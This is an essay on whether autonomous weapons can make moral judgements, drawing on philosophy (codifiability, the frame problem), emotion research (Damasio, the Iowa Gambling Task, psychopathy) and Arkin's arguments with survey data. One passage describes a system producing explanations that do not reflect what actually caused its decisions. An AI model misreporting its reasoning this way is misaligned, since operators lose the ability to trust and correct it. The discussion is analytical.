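Armed forces have used rules of this kind. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) describes American "signature strikes", in which the attackers do not know who the targets are but select them because their behaviour matches a pattern associated with militants. A dozen armed men moving together might match such a pattern whether they are going to an ambush or a burial.

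A defender of moral principles could reply that one rule covers all five cases: fire only at people who are taking part in the fighting and have not surrendered. The goats and the gunshots are evidence about whether the rule applies, and what they indicate can change while the rule stays the same. This is a good reply for the adults, but the child is a harder case, because a child who carries a rifle for the fighters may be taking part, and many soldiers would still think it wrong to shoot. Schieman, writing in the journal *Existenz* about weapons that comply with the laws of war, notes that a person can obey the law and still act immorally.

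The reply also leaves most of the drone's problem unsolved. Whether or not there is a true rule about surrender, something has to recognise a surrender when it happens, and no camera directly detects "taking part" or "surrendered". Purves, Jenkins and Strawser point out that many defenders of moral principles admit that rules have limits. John Stuart Mill thought that all rules of conduct would sometimes need exceptions. Brad Hooker, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best results, says that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination and judgement.

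### From uncodifiable morality to weapons

Purves and colleagues use the anti-codifiability thesis to argue that a programmed weapon could never make moral judgements. Philosophical Disquisitions sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons can make moral judgements only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot make moral judgements.

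Purves and colleagues spend little time on the first premise, since they think it obvious that computers follow step-by-step instructions. To argue that such instructions could not produce moral judgement, they rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised artificial intelligence research since its early decades. Dreyfus rejected what he called the "epistemic assumption", that a computer could reproduce complex human behaviour by using a system of formal rules. He thought that people act on a great deal of tacit, intuitive knowledge that no list of instructions could replicate. Purves and colleagues apply this to moral deliberation. They leave open whether moral judgement requires phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's intuitions about cases until they fit together, but they think that all of these are beyond a programmed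 machine.

They regard this objection as stronger than complaints about poor sensors, which better engineering could fix. If they are right, the objection also applies to every future weapon. Philosophical Disquisitions responds that both premises rest on very uncertain metaphysics, and that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to turn out false.

The word "codifiable" is also ambiguous, much like "emotion" in the sentimentalist argument, which that ambiguity weakened. McDowell's reasons suggest that nobody can state morality as a set of principles that a person without moral sense could apply. This doesn't imply that no program could produce the right verdicts, because a program might consist of a billion learned numbers from which nobody could extract a moral principle. If "codifiable" means "expressible as principles", the second premise is plausible but the first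 is doubtful. The first is plausible if the word means "computable by some program", but McDowell has given little reason to believe the second on that reading.

Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake: getting the facts wrong, making a bad moral judgement, and carrying out a good decision badly, e.g. too late. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target only 5% of the time because it is faster and better at finding the facts. Purves and colleagues object to such a machine mainly because it does not act for the right reasons.

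However, the funeral case casts some doubt on whether a machine could reach the 5%. A drone that mistakes the mourners for attackers has made a factual error, but it may have done so because it gave no importance to the body on the stretcher. Moral competence includes knowing which facts to look for, so a machine without it might also get many of the facts wrong.

### The frame problem

AI researchers ran into a similar difficulty outside ethics in 1969, when the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to represent the effects of actions in formal logic. A programmer can write down what each action changes, but it does not follow logically that everything else stays the same. The philosopher Seager gives the example of a system that dials a telephone number. It cannot infer that the number is the same afterwards unless someone adds a "frame axiom" saying that dialling does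 not change numbers. A robot with 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts to track could need nearly 100,000 such axioms, because most actions leave most facts unchanged.

Logicians have largely solved this version of the problem by formalising what they call the common sense law of inertia, which lets a system assume that things stay as they are unless something acts on them. But philosophers had meanwhile begun to use the name for a broader problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* recounts that Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which of the robot's beliefs to reconsider once it had started to do something.

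Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates the broader problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They teach the next robot, R2D1, to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. R2D1 is still outside the room, listing thousands of implications it has decided to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

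R2D1 fails because it has to consider each implication before dismissing it. A drone with a few seconds to decide about the man with the rifle would have the same problem if it first had to establish that the colour of his shoes and the phase of the moon were irrelevant.

Dennett thought that people, as well as machines, face the problem. To make a midnight snack, he has to know that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle and that opening the fridge will not cause a nuclear explosion. He does not consciously consider such facts, but his behaviour is sensitive to a huge number of them. If someone told him that the turkey was poisoned, for example, he would act differently. In the same way, a soldier on patrol is not thinking about funerals, but the sight of the stretcher changes how she interprets the gunfire.

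Fodor concluded that computers could not model the mind's most interesting activities. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* replies that his argument assumes a standard of rationality that no mind could meet. People do not consider everything that might be relevant, and they often miss things. If a soldier can act responsibly while considering only enough of the important facts, a drone would not have to consider more.

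### Emotion as a guide to what matters

It is still unclear how people find the important facts so quickly, since it seems that a person would have to retrieve a piece of information to find out that it was irrelevant. In 1987 Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions spare us this by "controlling the salience of features of perception and reasoning". He suggested that emotions temporarily work like perception, which partly ignores what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Similarly, a frightened soldier notices the rifle and the nearest wall, and most of what she knows does not come to mind.

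Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, accepts that emotions direct attention but denies that they must be cut off from knowledge to do so. An emotion represents its object as good or bad, and either representation draws the person's attention to the object. This can happen even when everything the person knows informs the emotion. Ignoring knowledge saves time and effort, which helps when there is a snake on the path. But Dennett's robot would probably need to remember where the exits were. Ignoring knowledge can also do harm, for example if a soldier's fear of gunfire persists after someone has told her that she is watching a funeral.

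Majeed traces the evaluation to the way emotions feel. But an evaluation that isn't felt could also direct attention, so de Sousa's proposal mainly supports emotion-like valuation.

Ransom argues in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* (2016) that even this is too generous. Michael Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) describes the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how people and machines are sensitive to relevance that depends on context. Ransom borrows Wheeler's distinction between deciding what matters within a known context and working out which context one is in. She accepts that emotions help with the first task. Once the soldiers know that they are in an ambush, fear may quickly rule out standing still.

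Ransom denies that emotions help people identify the context, because most emotional reactions already depend on it. A knife is a useful tool in the kitchen and a threat in an attacker's hand. A person must therefore know which situation she is in before she can react appropriately, so something other than the emotion must identify the situation. Dreyfus had worried that identifying the context leads to a regress, since an agent can recognise its present context only by features that matter in some broader context, which it must also recognise, and so on. Ransom considers a possible counterexample, a rabbit that flees from a hawk without working out the context. She replies that few things are as consistently bad for humans as hawks are for rabbits, and that a reflex is not the flexible intelligence that the frame problem is about.

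Ransom's conclusion seems a little too strong. A soldier might feel uneasy at the sight of a rifle before she has understood anything else, and the unease might make her keep looking until she notices the goats, from which she could infer that the man is a herder. Ransom is still right that she needs some other ability to make that inference, since unease alone would only make her nervous.

Emotions might also help people see that an act is wrong. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, responds to Jonna Vance and Preston Werner, who argue that people's attention tends to go to morally relevant features, such as someone wincing in pain. Hutton agrees that this explains why one passenger on a subway train notices a woman's discomfort and another does not. It also helps explain why the first passenger is less likely to misjudge her discomfort, since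 experiments consistently find that people report more accurately on what they attend to.

But Hutton argues that attention reveals only nonmoral facts, and that moral conclusions do not follow from such facts alone. Attention also does not explain why people sometimes abandon their moral beliefs. The young Leo Tolstoy believed that progress could justify capital punishment. He then watched an execution in Paris and decided that no theory of progress could justify it. He already knew what a guillotine does, so closer attention to the facts would not have changed his mind. Hutton thinks that emotion best explains how Tolstoy became aware that the execution was wrong.

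Tolstoy's experience matters most for the drone if the drone's rule is bad. If the rule permits an attack on a funeral whenever a senior commander is among the mourners, a drone with excellent attention would count the mourners correctly and then fire, whereas a soldier might be horrified and refuse. Armies might not want a weapon that could refuse. Bellaby argues that a machine capable of reflecting on its instructions could also reject them, and that it would be too unpredictable to use as a weapon.

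### Attention and judgement learned from examples

A machine might learn what to pay attention to without having emotions. Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks that use a mechanism called attention. For each piece of the input, the network computes how much weight to give to other pieces, and those with more weight have more influence on the next step. The network learns to compute these weights in training, when an algorithm scores its mistakes and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce the score. A network trained on enough examples of ambushes and funerals might learn to give the stretcher a lot of weight when it interprets the gunfire. It would not get stuck like R2D1, because it computes the weights together and does not have to prove separately that each detail is irrelevant.

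This would do much of what de Sousa thought emotions do, without any feeling. Whether it would do so without valuation is less clear. If the training score treated a dead farmer as no worse than a missed fighter, the network would probably not learn to check carefully for signs of farming. The designers' values would therefore shape its attention, but the finished network might have no internal state that marks options as good or bad. A soldier's emotions also respond to recent events. If she has nearly shot a child, she may be more careful for the rest of the day. To do the same, a network whose parameters no longer change would need some record of the near miss and a tendency to act more cautiously because of it, which would begin to resemble emotion-like valuation.

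Attention in this technical sense also applies only to what is already in the input. If the stretcher is outside the camera's view, weighting the input differently will not reveal it. The drone would still have to decide whether a second look is worth the delay.

Machine learning provides the most important reply to the claim that weapons need a moral code. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that programmers tell a learning machine how to generalise from sample cases, but not which moral principles to follow. It adds that engineers might one day emulate a human brain in a computer, which would not require a list of principles either. Dancy's particularism seems to support learning from cases, since he thinks that people manage without general principles. Bellaby objects that a learning weapon is still limited by its programming and what its makers gave it. This may well mean that its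 makers are responsible for what it does, which is his main concern. But upbringing and training also shape a soldier's judgement, so these limits don't by themselves show that a weapon has no judgement.

A more serious objection is that learned systems may fail in cases unlike their training data. Suppose that every surrendering fighter in the training images has raised his arms and is carrying a white cloth. A network that detects raised arms and one that detects white cloth would both classify every image correctly. But if a man raised his arms without carrying a cloth, only a drone using the first network would spare him. The designers could add images of such men, but they could not cover every case. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so 10,000 images would show fewer than 1% of the combinations. An enemy would also have good reason to create scenes unlike those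 in the training data.

People also meet unfamiliar cases. A new soldier may never have seen gunfire at a funeral, but she knows what funerals and grief are, and that may be enough to work out what is happening. A system trained on large amounts of human writing has also been exposed to many descriptions of funerals. The disagreement is then about how well such background knowledge carries over to new situations, and testing is a better way to find out than arguing about whether anyone can codify morality.

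### Recognising a wrong and understanding why it is wrong

A drone might handle all five people with rifles correctly and still not understand why it would be wrong to shoot four of them. The full list of abilities that Semler takes from Hills makes the difference more precise. Take the claim that it would be wrong to shoot a certain man, and the explanation that he is surrendering. According to Hills, someone who understands why it would be wrong can do six things:

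1. Follow another person's explanation of why it would be wrong.
2. Explain it in her own words.
3. Conclude that it would be wrong from the information that he is surrendering.
4. Draw the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case, e.g. a man too badly wounded to fight.
5. Give the right explanation when told that it would be wrong to shoot the surrendering man.
6. Give the right explanation when told that it would be wrong to shoot the wounded man.

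A drone that reliably holds its fire when someone surrenders is sensitive to context, but this shows only that it can respond to a surrender with the right decision. It may be unable to explain anything. A language model, by contrast, might explain very well why soldiers should spare those who surrender, but fail to recognise a surrender in a camera feed.

Understanding the reason for a rule is particularly important for noticing when the rule does not fit. A drone might have a rule to hold fire when a person raises both arms. That rule does not cover a man with a broken arm who raises the other one. An agent that understood why raised arms matter would see that the same reason applies to him. Training the drone on one-armed surrenders might produce the same decision, but it would not help with the next exception.

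It is less clear that acting responsibly requires an ability to explain. Many good soldiers would struggle to say why they held their fire, and we would not think less of their decisions. But the ability would be useful in a machine. If the drone could follow an explanation, a commander could tell it that the mourners were firing in honour of the dead man, and it could apply this to the next funeral. If it could also explain its own decisions, its operators might discover that it had been basing them on the presence of white cloth.

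They would discover this only if the explanation reflected what had caused the decision. A system could learn to produce good explanations separately from learning when to fire. It might then report that it spared a man because he was surrendering, when it had actually responded to the cloth. The operators would have no warning that it would shoot the next man who surrendered without a cloth.

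## Studies of people whose emotions are impaired

### Damasio's patients and the somatic marker hypothesis

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. He survived with his general intelligence apparently intact, but people who knew him reported that he became crude and had trouble keeping a job, though historians dispute some of the details. Neurologists have since studied similar patients more carefully. Most have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, such patients keep average intelligence and memory but cannot make proper decisions in daily life.

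In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of this region in an operation to remove a tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could not hold a job, lost his savings in a venture that friends had warned him against, and went through two divorces. He told Damasio that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did. Damasio suspected that Elliot decided badly because he felt so little.

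Another of Damasio's patients drove to the laboratory on an icy day. The driver ahead of him braked in panic and skidded off the road, but he drove calmly over the same patch of ice. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, and he spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When Damasio picked one, the man said it was fine. Feeling no fear had helped him on the ice, but he could not stop deliberating about a choice that hardly mattered. Dennett's robot R2D1 had a similar problem, as it was still listing irrelevant implications when the bomb exploded.

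Damasio explains such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. Suppose a soldier once fired too early and hit a shepherd, and her stomach tightened when she saw what she had done. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex links that bodily state to that kind of situation. When she next sees a distant man with a rifle, the link partly recreates the state, and firing seems bad to her before she has worked out why. This rules out some options early, so she has fewer to reason about.

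*Unconscious knowledge* explains that in Damasio's theory the brain often bypasses the body by using an "as-if body loop". This makes the theory easier to apply to machines, since a variable in a program might do the same job. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because someone who decides well with no measurable bodily reaction might be using the as-if loop.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published a card game meant to reproduce the patients' difficulties in a laboratory. The player receives $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty.

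| Per ten cards | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings | $1,000 | $500 |
| Penalties | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result | −$250 | +$250 |

According to *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, decks A and C carry five penalties in every ten cards, whereas B and D carry a single large one. Players know none of this at the start and must learn it by drawing cards.

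Bechara and his colleagues compared 44 healthy people with fewer than ten patients. The healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, but the patients kept going back to A and B. In 1997 the team ran the game again with ten healthy people and six patients who had damage on both sides of the region. This time they measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. They also asked the players what they thought was going on, first after twenty cards and then after every ten.

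Before they could say what was wrong with the bad decks, the healthy players had begun to avoid them and to sweat more when about to draw from one. None of the patients showed this rise in sweating. Three of the ten healthy players never worked out the game but still played well, while three of the six patients worked it out and still chose badly. If these results are right, knowing which decks are bad is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding them, and something else must guide the healthy players. Damasio's team thought it was the somatic marker.

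### What the players knew

An open question such as "what is going on in this game?" may miss much of what a player knows, because someone with a vague suspicion about deck B might not think it worth mentioning. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore asked specific questions instead. As Stocco and Fum (2007) summarise the result, players had explicit knowledge earlier than Bechara's team had claimed, and those who knew more also played better. They had this knowledge even before the point at which the 1997 players had begun to show the warning response. If so, the healthy players may simply have been acting on what they knew.

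Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that this retest had included no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They added that players often knew the best strategy without following it, and that their hypothesis was about what happens between knowing and doing. This is a reasonable answer for the patients, since three of them kept choosing decks they knew were bad. It is a weaker defense of the claim that bodily signals guide healthy people before they know anything about the decks.

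Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured players' skin conductance and questioned them after every ten cards to assess their knowledge. After about 40 cards, most players knew enough to guide their choices. The players did not sweat more before drawing from bad decks than from good ones at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) reports a similar negative result in a game whose odds changed during play, but leaves open whether the hypothesis or some other assumption behind the test is wrong.

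Even when the warning response appears, it may reflect the size of the stakes and not, as Damasio's team thought, how bad a deck is. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks but still preferred them. In 2001 North and O'Carroll found that people with spinal injuries in the neck, who had lost much of the feedback from their bodies, played as well as healthy people. Damasio could still explain this result by the as-if loop or by nerves that bypass the spinal cord.

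Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence reviewed this literature in 2006. They thought the theory elegant, but concluded that players could understand the payoffs consciously, that the skin response had several possible explanations, and that nobody had shown that bodily feedback causes good choices. The later experiments have done little to change that conclusion.

### A learner with no body

Whether the game calls for bodily feeling at all is something the payoffs themselves can answer. Imagine a program that stores one number for each deck, the average net result of the cards it has drawn from that deck so far. It draws one card from each deck, and after that it always draws from the deck with the highest average. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the original order of the cards, in which deck A's first penalty comes on its third card and deck B's only penalty, of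 $1,250, on its ninth. The averages then develop like this:

| Cards drawn from the deck | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| 5 | $10 | $100 | $30 | $50 |
| 9 | $0 | −$39 | $28 | $50 |
| 10 | −$25 | −$25 | $25 | $25 |

At first the program rates A and B higher because their early cards pay twice as much. It stops drawing from A after that deck's fifth card, when the average falls to $10, and from B after its ninth. If the pattern repeats every ten cards, C and D never average less than $25, so the program does not return to A or B. It takes only 14 of its 100 cards from the bad decks, all among the first 27, and finishes at least $1,850 ahead.

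This program has no body and feels nothing. It does need a stored value for each deck, which it updates with experience and uses to choose, and this is a very simple relative of emotion-like valuation. People may well use bodily signals to play the game, and engineers have built robots that play it with artificial ones. But a few lines of arithmetic are enough to play well, so good play alone is not evidence that a player needs such signals.

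The game is also much easier to learn from than the supply road. It shows every loss immediately and in dollars, whereas a drone that has killed a farmer may never detect the death, and it receives no figure for how bad the death was. Nobody would let a drone learn as the program does, by drawing from deck B until the large penalty arrives, so the drone's values would have to come from somewhere other than its own mistakes.

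### What the damage impairs

The running averages suggest a different explanation of the patients' play. Every player starts with a good impression of decks A and B and later has to give it up. Perhaps the patients form first impressions normally but are slow to reverse them. Fellows and Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the penalties in the bad decks came early. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex still played badly, presumably for some other reason.

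*Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes three explanations that Bechara's team had considered. The patients might be too attracted by rewards, not troubled enough by punishments, or insensitive to future consequences, whether good or bad. To test these, the team reversed the game so that the penalties were immediate and the rewards came later. The patients still chose badly, which suggested that they were insensitive to future consequences. But in this version the good decks looked worse at first, so the patients again had a first impression to overcome.

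Damasio might reply that a missing somatic marker would keep patients from reversing an impression, since deck B would never come to feel bad. That may be true, but the evidence supports only the claim that patients have trouble updating an option's value. It doesn't show that the value has to be a feeling or come from the body.

The early Iowa studies were small, and some of their samples overlapped. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 studies, with 994 people with some kind of brain injury and 1,194 controls. The injured players scored 0.57 standard deviations lower on average. If scores are normally distributed, about 28% of the injured players would still beat the average healthy player. The two groups did not differ over the first twenty cards, as one would expect if both start out ignorant and the healthy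 players then learn faster.

The pooled studies do not clearly tie poor play to damage in the region that Damasio emphasised. Moore and colleagues could not compare injury sites statistically because too few studies gave the necessary information, and the individual results conflict. One study found that 27 patients with ventromedial damage played worse than healthy people and that 29 with dorsolateral damage did not. In another, 15 patients with prefrontal damage did no worse than 30 controls. A third found poor play after strokes in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. People can evidently fail at this game for many reasons, some of which probably have little to do with emotion.

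Ventromedial damage can also improve decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021) describes a betting task in which patients with this damage showed less bias than usual. One patient, who had damage on both sides, also had an advantage that willingness to bet more could not explain. A single patient is weak evidence, but his case suggests that the feelings that steer people away from deck B can also mislead them.

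Other recent work concerns choices that affect someone else, which are closer to those made on the road. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (2025) compared 28 patients with ventromedial damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. The ventromedial patients had trouble learning to win rewards for others, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how much empathy they reported. If their reports are accurate, the patients could feel for other people and still fail to learn what would benefit them, which would give a designer more reason to worry about learning than about feeling. However, people with this kind of damage may misjudge their own empathy.

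### Moral judgement after brain damage

In 2007 Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested moral judgment, which the card games do not. They gave moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, twelve patients with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. The groups largely agreed about dilemmas in which nobody had to hurt anyone directly and about cases in which someone would do harm for selfish reasons. But the ventromedial patients were considerably more willing to approve of sacrifices such as smothering a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone in hiding.

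Emotion seems to affect such judgements, but May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, argues that the experiment counts against the stronger view that moral judgement requires emotion. The patients still made moral judgements, most of which were ordinary, and a utilitarian would say that the unusual ones were correct. He adds that brain damage is a crude way to remove a feeling, because the damaged area may also help a person notice morally relevant facts.

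Young and colleagues reported a different abnormality in nine patients in 2010. Healthy people severely condemn failed attempts to harm someone, such as putting sugar in a friend's coffee in the belief that it is poison. The patients judged these attempts more permissible than healthy people did, apparently because nobody was hurt. They could probably tell what the poisoner intended, but they gave the intention less weight than other people do.

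A soldier who judged in this way would be at a disadvantage on the supply road. If a man aims at the patrol and his rifle jams, he has hurt no one, but his intention is strong evidence of what he is likely to do next. A drone that estimated his intention perfectly would also misjudge him if its rule gave that estimate too little weight. The soldier and the drone would be making the same error, and the patients' results do not show that only a feeling could correct it.

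### What psychopaths understand

Elliot grew up with normal emotions and lost them as an adult. Psychopathy begins in childhood, so psychopaths might show what happens to someone who never had the usual emotions. Clinicians diagnose psychopathy from traits such as callousness, a lack of guilt, manipulativeness and impulsiveness, usually with a checklist scored from an interview and the person's records.

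In 1995, James Blair tested whether psychopaths understand the difference between a moral rule and a convention. Hitting another pupil breaks a moral rule, while wearing pyjamas to school breaks a convention. Most children can tell the two apart by about age three and a half. They regard hitting as more serious and say it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, proposes that children learn to avoid hurting others because they find their victims' distress unpleasant. When a child hits someone who then cries, the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, links hitting to the unpleasantness of the crying. When the child later thinks of hitting, the amygdala passes an expectation of something bad to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to steer the child away from it. On this account,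 the aversion doesn't depend on a rule, so a teacher's permission to hit makes no difference. Psychopaths react less to other people's distress, and Blair infers that they learn this aversion poorly.

Blair's experiment seemed to confirm that psychopaths distinguish less than other people do between moral rules and conventions. But according to Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, it compared only ten psychopaths with ten other people. Unexpectedly, the psychopaths treated conventions as if they were moral rules, rating breaches of them as just as serious and just as wrong regardless of what an authority said. They may have condemned everything because they were prisoners who wanted to show that they knew right from wrong.

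Aharoni and colleagues removed that motive in 2012. They told 109 prisoners that the community regarded exactly half of the listed acts as moral violations and asked them to identify which ones, so the prisoners could no longer condemn everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the prisoners sorted the acts. However, the parts of the score measuring emotional deficits and antisocial behaviour were each associated with lower accuracy, so Blair's idea may be partly right.

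Blair could not fully replicate his result in two later studies, one of adults and one of children. In 2019, Larsen counted 1,723 citations of the original experiment but only 346 and 163 of the follow-ups. Many writers who use psychopaths in arguments about machines may therefore be relying on a finding that has not held up well.

The largest body of evidence also suggests that psychopathy is only weakly related to unusual moral judgement. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.14 between the two, which means that differences in psychopathy account for roughly 2% of the differences in moral judgement. The correlation was 0.16 for sacrificial dilemmas. For tests of how people reason about moral problems, it was 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

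Even 0.14 may be too high, because the published studies averaged 0.18 and the unpublished ones 0.03, although this difference just missed statistical significance. Marshall and colleagues also had to count willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of deficient judgement, which a utilitarian would object to.

But fewer than a tenth of the participants came from prisons or other forensic settings. Most were students or members of the public, many of whom had filled in self-report questionnaires. These may measure the emotional core of psychopathy poorly, since in some studies they shared less than 3% of their variance with clinicians' ratings of it. A large deficit in severe psychopaths could be hard to see in this sample, though Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference between types of sample.

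### Missing emotions and weak emotions

If psychopaths make almost normal moral judgements, moral judgement may not need much emotion, or psychopaths may have more emotion than people suppose.

May takes the first view. He accepts that emotion matters for moral development, because small children cannot yet reason well and need something quick to direct their attention to what matters. He also accepts that it matters for motivation, since many psychopaths seem to know what is wrong but not care. But he denies that adults who have learned to make moral judgements still need emotion to make them. Patients with ventromedial damage acquired in adulthood fit this account fairly well, because their moral judgement stays mostly intact while their conduct gets worse.

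He also doubts that the psychopath's main problem is emotional. Psychopaths are typically impulsive, easily distracted, deluded about their own importance and slow to learn from punishment. One broke into a house, beat the old man who lived there because he would not stop screaming, and then lay down and slept until the police woke him. Compassion would have prevented the beating, but even without it, a man with ordinary foresight would have left the house. This supports Semler's interpretation that psychopaths fall short because they govern themselves badly.

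Larsen thinks researchers have tested a theory that nobody should hold, that psychopaths have no emotions. The evidence suggests that their emotions are weaker than other people's. He compares them to people with poor eyesight, who can still see. If moral judgement rests on emotion, a person needs only a weak negative feeling about murder to judge it wrong, and a weaker one about theft to judge it less wrong. Psychopaths should then pass the usual tests, in which people mostly judge whether an act is right or wrong. They should differ from other people in how wrong they think an act is, which Larsen says nobody has tested directly.

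Larsen admits that his proposal is hard to test, because if every feeling is weaker by the same proportion, a psychopath will still rank all wrongs in the usual order. He suggests asking people at what point an act becomes bad enough to be illegal, since psychopaths might draw that line higher.

Multiplying all the drone's values by the same positive number changes none of its choices. Similarly, if a psychopath's emotions were all weakened by the same proportion, and his choices depended only on their relative strength, he should behave like everyone else. To explain why he behaves worse, some feelings must be weaker relative to others, just as the drone's choice changed only when the farmer's life lost value relative to stopping a fighter. In Blair's account, other people's distress in particular has too little effect on the psychopath. A designer would then need to consider how strongly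 a machine weighs harm to others compared with its other goals, not how intense its states are overall.

### From patients to machines

Removing emotion from a human brain, which relies on it, is different from designing a system that never had it. Petrol and diesel engines both need a way to ignite their fuel, but a petrol engine needs spark plugs, while a diesel engine uses compression. Someone who had only ever seen petrol engines might wrongly conclude from a few breakdowns that every engine needs a spark.

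The evidence from these patients may support a conclusion of that second kind. Elliot knew the facts and could reason about them, but when he had to choose, little in him made one option count for more than another. A machine probably also needs something that gives options different weights. The program with four running averages shows that a very simple mechanism can be enough when the task is simple and somebody supplies the scores. Lethal decisions are not simple in this way, and the human evidence does not show what mechanism would work for them.

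Something similar to May's point about development may apply to learning machines. A child learns that hitting is bad partly from the victim's tears, and a training score can play that part for a machine. The finished system might then manage without the score, as May thinks a mature adult can manage without the emotion.

Three of Bechara's six patients could explain which decks were bad but kept drawing from them. Many psychopaths give normal answers to moral questions but still commit serious crimes. Good answers are therefore weak evidence of good conduct in people, and there is no obvious reason to trust them more from a machine, whether or not it works like a brain. A drone's makers would still have to test what it does when a man with a rifle comes into view, even if its software could explain the law of war well.

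## Surveys of soldiers and of the public

### Arkin's case for robots without fear or anger

Damasio's patient Elliot seemed to decide badly because he felt too little, but the more familiar worry in war is that strong emotions lead to bad decisions. A soldier who has just watched a friend die may want revenge, and a frightened one may shoot at whatever moves. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots without such feelings could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He does not expect them to be perfect, and he admits that engineers still need to make them better at telling combatants from civilians.

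He gives six reasons for his view:

1. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who somebody is.
2. It may eventually have much better sensors than a person has.
3. Its designers can leave out anger, frustration and fear.
4. It need not suffer from scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe.
5. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
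6. It can watch the soldiers it works with and report their crimes, and its presence may discourage them.

Better sensors and faster processing would help a robot with emotions just as much as one without. The first reason is probably the strongest, because a soldier who waits for a second look at the man with the rifle may get shot, while the drone's owners risk only the drone. In the earlier calculation, a second look carried a penalty of 2 units and scored 7. If the danger to a soldier raised that penalty to 10, a second look would score −1, and a soldier who set the penalty for killing a farmer at 50 would do better to fire at once. But a drone with a human pilot thousands of kilometres away also removes this danger, so an army can avoid risking a soldier and still have a person make the decision.

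Arkin illustrates scenario fulfilment with the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members, expecting an attack, reported that the aircraft was descending towards them when the ship's data showed it climbing. A machine would probably have read the altitude correctly. But a machine can misread a scene even without stress, as the network did when it ignored raised arms because it had learned to look for white cloth.

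### The US Army's survey in Iraq

Arkin also argues that human soldiers set a low standard. His main evidence is a survey by a US Army mental health team, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in August and September 2006. It was the Army's fourth such study of the war and the first to cover battlefield ethics. Arkin lists the findings, which include these:

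| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for damaging private property unnecessarily | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

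About 10% of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report this as those with low levels. Troops who had lost a member of their team also reported more violations.

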